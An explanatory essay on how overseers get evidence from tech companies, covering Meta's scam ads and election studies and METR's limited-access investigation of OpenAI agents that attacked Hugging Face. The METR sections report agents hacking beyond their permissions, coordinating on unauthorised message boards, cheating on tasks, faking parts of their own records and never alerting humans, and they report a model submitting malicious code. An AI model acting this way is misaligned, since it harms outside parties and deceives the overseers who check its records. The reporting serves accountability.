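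The ministry's November 2024 review suggests that the searches did not fully reassure it. The ministry measured the problem with police figures, which it described as still high. It found that Meta had introduced only telephone checks, and only for new advertisers. It urged all five companies to consider asking for identity documents. It also suggested that they let users look up past adverts for a certain period, whereas Meta's change to the Ad Library made past adverts less visible. But the ministry only recommended these steps. The evidence that Meta tried to influence what officials saw is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed their decision.

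On 7 August 2026 seven Japanese ministries and agencies jointly asked Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X for stronger measures, according to the Digital Agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026). The measures are still voluntary, although the cabinet had said in July that it would consider legislation if necessary. The companies had to submit plans by 16 October and must report results by 16 March 2027, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the request, *SNS等におけるなりすまし詐欺広告に関する対策の強化について* (2026). The reports should include how many advertisers each company verified, how it verified them, and how many adverts it refused because an identity check failed. Officials will then have much more information than a keyword search gives them, but the companies will still supply the numbers.

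Thailand, one of the markets where Meta used its playbook, went further and ordered identity checks for all social media advertisers, with enforcement expected from early November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand mandates biometric IDV for all social media advertisers to curb scams* (2026). Meta had announced in March 2026 that it would expand verification, according to PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams across Facebook, WhatsApp* (2026).

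### The European Commission's preliminary finding

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to make a yearly assessment of the risks their services create and to reduce those risks. These assessments could help an overseer decide where to look, but the platforms write them. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the risk from scam adverts was.

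Meta's first four annual assessments all identified the risk of scam adverts, but the Commission complained that the risk stayed largely unchanged while Meta failed to learn from experience. It also said that Meta had paid too little attention to tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated adverts in which a public figure appears to have profited from an investment. An overseer relying on the assessments would have learned too little about how the scams worked.

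The Commission had sources other than Ad Library searches, including Meta's answers to its questions, public evidence from outside the company, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It found that millions of scam adverts had appeared billions of times on screens in the EU. Consumer groups belonging to the federation BEUC ran their own check by reporting adverts they considered illegal. Meta rejected nearly 43 percent of these reports, according to BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026). The Commission's announcement does not mention the Ad Library searches, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the account from Japan.

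According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam adverts and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the last year. These are again counts of what Meta caught. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind the adverts, for instance by verifying advertisers, and to make it easier to report large numbers of suspected scams.

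The finding is preliminary, and Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before the Commission decides whether Meta broke the law. A fine could reach 6 percent of Meta's worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion on its 2025 figures. That is more than the 4.8 percent of revenue that staff thought verification might cost. But the fine is uncertain and Meta would pay it only once, while the lost revenue could recur every year.

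## Research by permission: Facebook's 2020 election studies

Researchers who want to know how Facebook affects its users have the same difficulty as the Japanese officials, because Meta holds most of the evidence. Before the 2020 US election the company, then still called Facebook, agreed to study the question with outside academics. The agreement gave Meta very little influence over the findings but more over what the academics examined.

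Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose its 15 other members. The two sides divided the work and decisions as follows.

| Task | Who did it or decided |
|---|---|
| Proposing questions and designs | The academics, with advice from Meta's researchers |
| Rejecting a design | Meta, but only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds |
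| Paying | Meta paid for recruitment, participants and data collection, while the academics took no money |
| Running the surveys | NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago |
| Holding the raw data | Meta |
| Final say on analysis and wording | The lead academics |
| Reviewing papers before publication | Meta, which could ask only for changes that protected confidential or personal information |

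The team registered its analysis plans before the data were available, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the project's papers. Registering them first made it harder for either side to pick a favourable outcome afterwards. The team also agreed to stop any experiment that did unexpected harm, for example if it reduced the share of people who intended to vote by significantly more than five percentage points.

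The academics never had the raw data on individual users. Meta's staff ran most of the first analyses. The academics checked the code, looked at results over shared screens and, where possible, repeated the analyses on Meta's secure system using data without names or other identifying details.

### Replacing the ranked feed

Facebook and Instagram use algorithms to choose which posts each user sees first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested a feed that showed the newest posts first. The sample was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Participants had accepted invitations that appeared at the top of their feeds in August 2020. The researchers randomly assigned some to the chronological feed,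 left the rest with the ranked one, and compared the groups from 24 September to 23 December.

The chronological feed changed what people did and saw. They spent 21 percent less time on Facebook, according to Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a blog post by a researcher who had earlier worked for the company. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the main changes in what Facebook users saw:

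- The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds.
- The share of uncivil posts fell by almost half.
- Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent of the feed, and posts from the opposing side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 percent. Moderate and mixed sources made up the difference.

Despite this, three months of the chronological feed did not significantly change how far apart people were on political issues, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

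The experiment could have missed a very small effect. Eckles had predicted effects of 0.02 standard deviations or less on the survey answers, and the standard errors of the estimates were 0.01 or more. Even at 0.01, the usual statistical test would detect a true effect of 0.02 only about half the time. Such an effect would be tiny for one person but could still matter across the 231 million people in the United States who used Facebook each month.

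Guess and colleagues also warned that three months may be too short, and that participants' friends still had ranked feeds. A ranked feed could affect politics by rewarding people for writing angrier posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers cannot measure this effect.

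### What the project's observer saw

The project had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (not the legal scholar who wrote about information capture). He sat in on 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts and internal documents. In an article for Science, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

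Some academics had wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation or helped people believe true things, but Meta refused. It let the researchers only remove or weaken things Facebook already did, such as ranking posts or showing reshared ones. The experiments therefore could not show how much Facebook might improve if it were designed differently.

The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Michael Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team had asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta had refused. After Science accepted the team's paper, an academic said it would have been nice to have such data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another paper in the project was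 using. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. When they discussed methods, though, he found that Meta's researchers readily offered suggestions.

Meta also influenced the order of the project's 17 planned papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on the platforms first. They had told Michael Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. When the first four papers came out in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. But the experiments were also the quickest to analyse and had a good chance of getting into a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order.

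The refusal to test new features is the clearest evidence of steering, because Michael Wagner describes it as a limit Meta imposed. The missing network data and the order of the papers are also consistent with steering, but they have ordinary explanations that he could not rule out.

Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Guess called the project a successful model for producing credible evidence while protecting users' privacy. Michael Wagner agreed that the academics could not have done this research without Meta, but objected that a company that grants access can also decide which studies are possible.

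The academics controlled what they wrote, but not how Meta described it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" caused harmful polarisation. Stroud told Platformer, in *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, that the papers did not support all of his statements. Michael Wagner added that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

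### Meta changed the ranking during the experiment

An experiment on feeds needs a comparison group whose feed the researchers understand. In September 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter in *Science* by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranked feed around the election. These "break-glass" measures were meant to reduce the news people saw from untrustworthy sources while false claims of voter fraud were spreading. They affected the comparison group, which had kept the ranked feed, and the 2023 paper did not report them.

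Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the temporary changes using a separate Meta dataset on how often people saw links to news sites. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of these views was about 24 percent lower than in the rest of the period they studied. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the temporary changes might explain a considerable part of this difference.

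If the ranked feed had 59.1 percent as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, and the temporary changes had cut the ranked feed's usual level by 24 percent throughout the experiment, that usual level would be roughly 78 percent of the chronological feed's (59.1 ÷ 0.76). But the drop began on 3 November, so it covers only 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

| Assumption about the temporary changes | Untrustworthy content in the usual ranked feed, compared with the chronological feed |
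|---|---|
| They had no effect | 41% lower |
| They cut it by 24% from 3 November | 32% lower |
| They cut it by 24% for the whole experiment | 22% lower |

On these assumptions, Facebook's usual ranking still showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but its advantage was smaller than the paper suggested. The figures are only illustrative, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the calculation assumes that the changes did not affect the chronological feed. A surge of false stories about the election could also have distorted the 24 percent estimate.

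The finding on political attitudes is harder to correct. The experiment still shows that a chronological feed made no detectable difference compared with the ranking Facebook used that autumn. If the usual ranking was more divisive, replacing it in an ordinary year might have had a larger effect. However, in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which ran on the same dates, the share of posts from like-minded sources stayed roughly stable in the group with the ordinary ranked feed.

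Guess and colleagues replied that their conclusions stood and that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Science's editor, Holden Thorp, wrote an editorial to make sure readers knew about the problem, but told the Wall Street Journal that no correction was needed, according to the Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

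Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures, and Facebook had announced publicly that it was changing its ranking. But Michael Wagner told Thorp that the researchers had not discussed the changes widely. Both accounts can be true, since a research team could not learn from a general announcement when each of 63 changes began or what it did. The public still does not know the exact dates and effects of most of them.

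There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the experiment, and it had an obvious reason to limit false claims after a disputed election. Bagchi and colleagues do not accuse Meta of trying to influence the study, but they warn that a company could improve its ranking while it knows researchers are watching. The academics had to register their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its feed. With a dated log of major ranking changes, the researchers could have analysed the weeks before and after 3 November separately.

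### From permission to a legal right

Bagchi and colleagues could check the earlier result only because Meta had released the dataset of news links. When they published their letter, Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022.

Meta had also closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. Journalists and researchers had used the tool, which Meta bought in 2016, to see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were spreading fastest. Meta had complained that CrowdTangle was misleading because it counted likes, comments and shares instead of how many people saw a post. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, does include view counts, but researchers have to apply to use it and most commercial newsrooms are not eligible.

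Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. For data that only the company holds, they apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European base, which is Ireland for both Meta and X. The regulator checks the researchers' independence, funding and data security, and if it approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. This second route opened on 29 October 2025.

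A platform can ask the regulator to change a data request if the platform does not have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. In the 2020 project, Meta itself judged whether a study was lawful, feasible and protective enough of privacy to go ahead.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, for example with software that copies posts, and its application process created further obstacles. The Commission had opened the case almost two years earlier, so a researcher who wanted to study a particular election could have been proved right long after the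 vote. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome.

Legal access also has limits. A project has to concern risks to people in the EU or what platforms do about those risks, so a study of an American election might not qualify. Under Article 40, researchers can ask for data, including the results of tests that a company ran itself, but the company does not have to change anyone's feed for an experiment.

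Researchers still need to know what data to ask for. The EU's rules require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, which might have prevented the confusion over network data in 2020. But the platforms write these overviews themselves, and researchers are unlikely to request a dataset that an overview leaves out. Michael Wagner suggested legal protection for researchers employed by platforms, so that they could speak more openly about what data their companies have.

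### Experiments without the company

Some researchers now run experiments without a platform's help. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues ran one on X, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find hostile political posts and move them up or down the feed, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. Tucker and Allen (2025) report in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that changing how visible these posts were affected how people felt about supporters of the other party. Meta had not let the academics test this kind of new design in 2020. But the extension worked only in a web browser, so participants had to stop using X's phone app. The researchers also could not see the company's internal data.

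Another experiment on X raises a question about the 2020 design. X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers can assign people to either without the company changing anything. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes how Gauthier and colleagues did this for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their opinions, but those who switched the other way did not become less so. One reason was that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they switched to the chronological feed.

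Guess and colleagues tested only the switch from a ranked to a chronological feed, which on X had no effect comparable to that of the reverse switch. Facebook in 2020 may have worked differently, but its users would also have kept the friends, pages and groups they had found through the ranked feed when they moved to the chronological one.

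## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: who sets the scope

European law now gives researchers a right to some of the data held by social media platforms, but outsiders who want to examine an AI company mostly need its permission, as the academics did at Facebook in 2020. Under new laws and pledges, some companies will have to hire auditors, but most outside testing so far has been voluntary. OpenAI says outside assessors give it extra protection against "self-confirmation", the risk that its own staff find what they expect.

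An outside evaluator needs enough time, the right to publish, and access to the company's models, records and staff. If the evaluator can run a model, it can change the conditions and see whether the model behaves differently, which it can't do with records of past behaviour alone. The records should include the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, because the same action can have an innocent or a deceptive reason. Staff can tell the evaluator which records exist and what they leave out. On a short visit, an evaluator will probably spend most of its time on material the company has already gathered.

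METR, an American nonprofit, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to assess the risks of their models. Donations fund its work, and in August 2026 it reported new commitments of about $71 million over six months. Although it doesn't need the companies' money, it still needs their permission to work inside them.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, some of its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 July OpenAI and METR agreed on an outside investigation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried it out. The terms below come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

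| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July 2026, as defined by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed |
| Out of scope | Earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies |
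| Time on site | Six days over three visits (the original plan was two days) |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Models | No access to the model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Publication | METR could describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |

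Some accounts give a shorter period. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had allowed access to data from only one week. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) own summary of the work, also gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI defined. METR's full report gives the longer period but explains that nearly all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later, when the tests that led to the attack began.

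OpenAI told METR that it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR's records supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope.

There is good evidence that these terms kept METR from asking questions it otherwise would have. The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones on that list, but the agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

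OpenAI asked for the seventh question, about the test. METR found that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding suits OpenAI because it puts part of the blame on the test, but it is also useful to anyone who designs such tests.

The reasons for the narrow scope are less clear. OpenAI was still investigating the incident, and a small investigation could start at once. It also openly described the excluded events in a talk at a security conference on 6 August. METR accepted the terms and published them, so readers could see what it had not examined.

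### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

METR could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. Its main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording what one agent did and thought, along with the messages that agents left one another on an unauthorised message board.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
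| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

During the first visit, METR asked for more data. OpenAI supplied another 200 transcripts and a full copy of the message board, but the copy arrived late on the last day. METR wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August it proposed that OpenAI provide broader data, and offered to continue without that data if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it, saying the full data would take much longer to collect.

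On the second visit, METR measured how much was missing from its transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the true coverage at roughly 30 percent.

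OpenAI had assembled the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. That's a natural way to start looking for an attack, but it depends on knowing which signs to look for. METR could detect the gap because it could compare the first list with a second one from the message board.

METR described the gap in the draft it sent on 7 August. Five days later OpenAI confirmed the gap and invited METR back to examine a fuller set of data. OpenAI may have collected the extra data because it wanted a better report. It also had a reputational reason, because METR would otherwise have told the public that most of the relevant activity was missing.

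For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board during the attack. METR sampled another 100 messages, found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and identified the likely agent for six more. If 10 percent of the messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, a random sample of 100 would have produced 99 or more matches only about three times in 10,000.

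The fuller data changed METR's findings. On its third visit, METR learned that some agents had successfully faked small parts of their own records, and it found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts. It would have missed this if the investigation had ended after two days, as planned.

The test is limited because the message board data also came from OpenAI. METR worked with an OpenAI researcher to check that the parts of the board it did not receive contained no messages. But agents had also communicated elsewhere, so an agent that never used the board could be missing from both lists. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction.

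### Relying on the company's own model

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, so three people could not read them in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's staff then mostly read passages that the agents had selected.

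METR's staff largely depended on AI assistants to choose what they read, and those assistants ran on a model made by OpenAI, the company under investigation. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that its assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case an assistant failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR did not catch the assistants lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended any of this.

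OpenAI said that after the attack it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and that even its own researchers could not use it. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that METR could not give the model the same task under different conditions.

### What OpenAI could take out

METR's private report for OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

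METR addresses this problem by stating on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers therefore learn that something important is missing, even if they can't learn what. They have to trust METR's judgment about importance, but METR has at least seen the missing text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic similarly showed METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts.

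OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In the Facebook project, Meta could ask only for changes that protected confidential or personal information. METR does not say that OpenAI could insist on changes beyond redactions, but METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It says this worry affected its judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

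This kind of influence is hard to trace because the company doesn't have to ask for anything. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften a sentence before the company sees it. We know about the pressure in this case only because METR disclosed it.

### The critics, and what the public learned

METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. METR's ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking the claims in that report was out of scope.

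Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained to OpenAI on 2 September that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He objected that METR could not examine the message boards that agents had been using since May or the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had still not told him how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access, or whether it had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests, as some reports claimed.

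A week later Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused METR any information, and why it had supplied data for such a short period. He pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June. If so, at least some of this activity came before the events METR examined most closely. Blumenthal also cited a Time report that quoted an OpenAI employee as saying related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. Investigating that claim was outside METR's scope.

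Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI another 16 questions, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, objected that, as far as they knew, the only people who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They proposed a federal body with the staff to investigate serious AI incidents and the power to compel documents and testimony. It could work with outside experts such as METR.

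Yet Casar's letter is also good evidence that the public learned a great deal from the investigation. He wrote that the reports had revealed an incident "far larger" than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested, and cited METR's findings that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR also found that none of the agents in its records had alerted a human and that only a handful had considered it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said the two reports exposed details that ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI.

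Casar took one of his unanswered questions, whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, from METR's published account of what it had not covered. Publishing an evaluation's exclusions can therefore show other overseers where to look next, although a letter from a member of Congress does not force a company to give access.

METR has also used voluntary access to criticise companies directly. It reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report about AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic had chosen the question and the evidence, but in May 2026 METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey on which Anthropic relied provided little evidence about the level of risk.

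These examples suggest that outside evaluators don't simply approve whatever a company shows them. They provide less evidence about topics the company excludes from evaluation. METR's findings about the July attack embarrassed OpenAI, but they don't show whether the earlier incidents in training were more or less serious.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR had worked on broader terms earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information on how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small operations of this kind, but could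 not have made them highly resistant to attempts to shut them down.

None of the companies had the right to approve METR's public report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to get approval for certain evaluation reports. This time METR sent each company a private report, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. As a courtesy, METR also showed the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response.

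The assessment covered each company's overall use of AI and was not tied to the release of a new model, while the later investigation covered a single attack. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual practice of assessing one model at release. A company can use a powerful model internally before releasing it, and a check at release would come too late to find problems from that period.

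Each company could leave the project without any announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information. A reader who sees four names on the report cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left after an awkward finding. Naming the participants at the start would have solved this problem, but it might also have deterred some from joining.

METR acknowledged other compromises. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons makes overseers' work harder, because someone with time to examine one company in depth would want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

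### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the Journal that an investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

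The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes both. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

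OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, but did not specify what they had done.

Parts of both accounts could be true. A researcher whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it something he has no permission to share. A company can also use a confidentiality rule against conversations it dislikes for other reasons. Outsiders can't judge which happened here without knowing what the researchers shared. There is no public evidence that OpenAI dismissed them to influence what METR examined.

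The dismissals could still make employees less forthcoming with evaluators. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had made OpenAI's culture less open to disagreement about safety. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably answer only the exact questions asked, as former Facebook employees said that company's researchers did. An evaluator can then miss a problem even if everyone it spoke to told the truth.

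METR's summer investigation gives two examples of what staff can add. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period METR was investigating. Another pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why the models had worked together. METR was not allowed to investigate that explanation, but it could publish it for others to follow up.

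Company staff can also initiate evaluations. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, a project that METR says an Anthropic employee initiated.

METR still published criticism of OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October it reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the company has since extended the monitoring's coverage.

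### Government testers

Governments can put more pressure on a company than METR can. Under a June 2026 US executive order, companies may give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is formally voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

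In practice a company may find it hard to refuse. That same month, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards on one of its models. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI then both got the government's go-ahead before widely releasing their latest models, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive".

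METR's main response to a refusal is to tell readers what it did not see. A government that can restrict sales of a model has much more bargaining power, but it also needs people who know what to ask for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main body for testing AI, had a budget of $15 million. According to Axios, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the center needed $84 million a year to carry out the government's AI plan.

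The public also knows less about the terms of American government testing than about METR's. In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration would not release details of its AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There may be good reasons to keep some test results secret, especially if they show how to misuse a model. But without a published list of the subjects covered, Congress and outside researchers can't tell which risks the government has examined and which it has left to the companies. A company might also negotiate a narrow test and then say its model had passed government review.

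Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, began without a legal power to demand models and has relied on companies' cooperation, but its access can still be extensive. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and its internet access on, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

The institute published its analysis that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The paper describes replays of the scenario that gave the model different information about its target, to see whether the model would still attack. METR could not run that experiment on OpenAI's deactivated model.

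## What AI companies publish about their models

Government testers and outside evaluators can examine only a few AI models closely. They can start with what companies publish when deciding which models to test, and for what. A system card is a report that a company releases with a model, describing the tests it ran and their results. If the company reports that the model gave real help with a dangerous biology task, an outside tester might examine that risk first and spend less time on one the company rated as low. Companies mostly choose what goes into these cards, although new laws require some of them to publish safety frameworks.

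Public leaderboards rank different companies' models on one scale, so a tester with time for three models can begin with the top three. Press releases and regulatory filings cite these scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) calls them a "governance instrument". There is less evidence about how officials use the scores. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten experts on AI evaluation, some of whom said that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and read them without going into detail. Such readers are likely to miss selective reporting, because the headline result can be accurate even when unfavourable results are left out.

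### Meta's 27 versions before Llama 4

The best-known leaderboard, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores determines how often each should win. A model 100 points ahead should win about 64 percent of the time.

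Companies can also enter unreleased models under code names and see the scores privately. The site lists only publicly available models, so a company can test many versions, release the one that scores best and leave the other scores unpublished.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these hidden versions. Between January and March 2025, they used a program to collect 5,864 comparisons from the site and ask the models who they were. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ranking. Many of the code-named models gave answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta." The researchers attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and could not identify another 14. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

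These counts are approximate, since a model can misidentify its developer. The period also came just before Meta released Llama 4, so Meta may have been testing more than usual. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than others.

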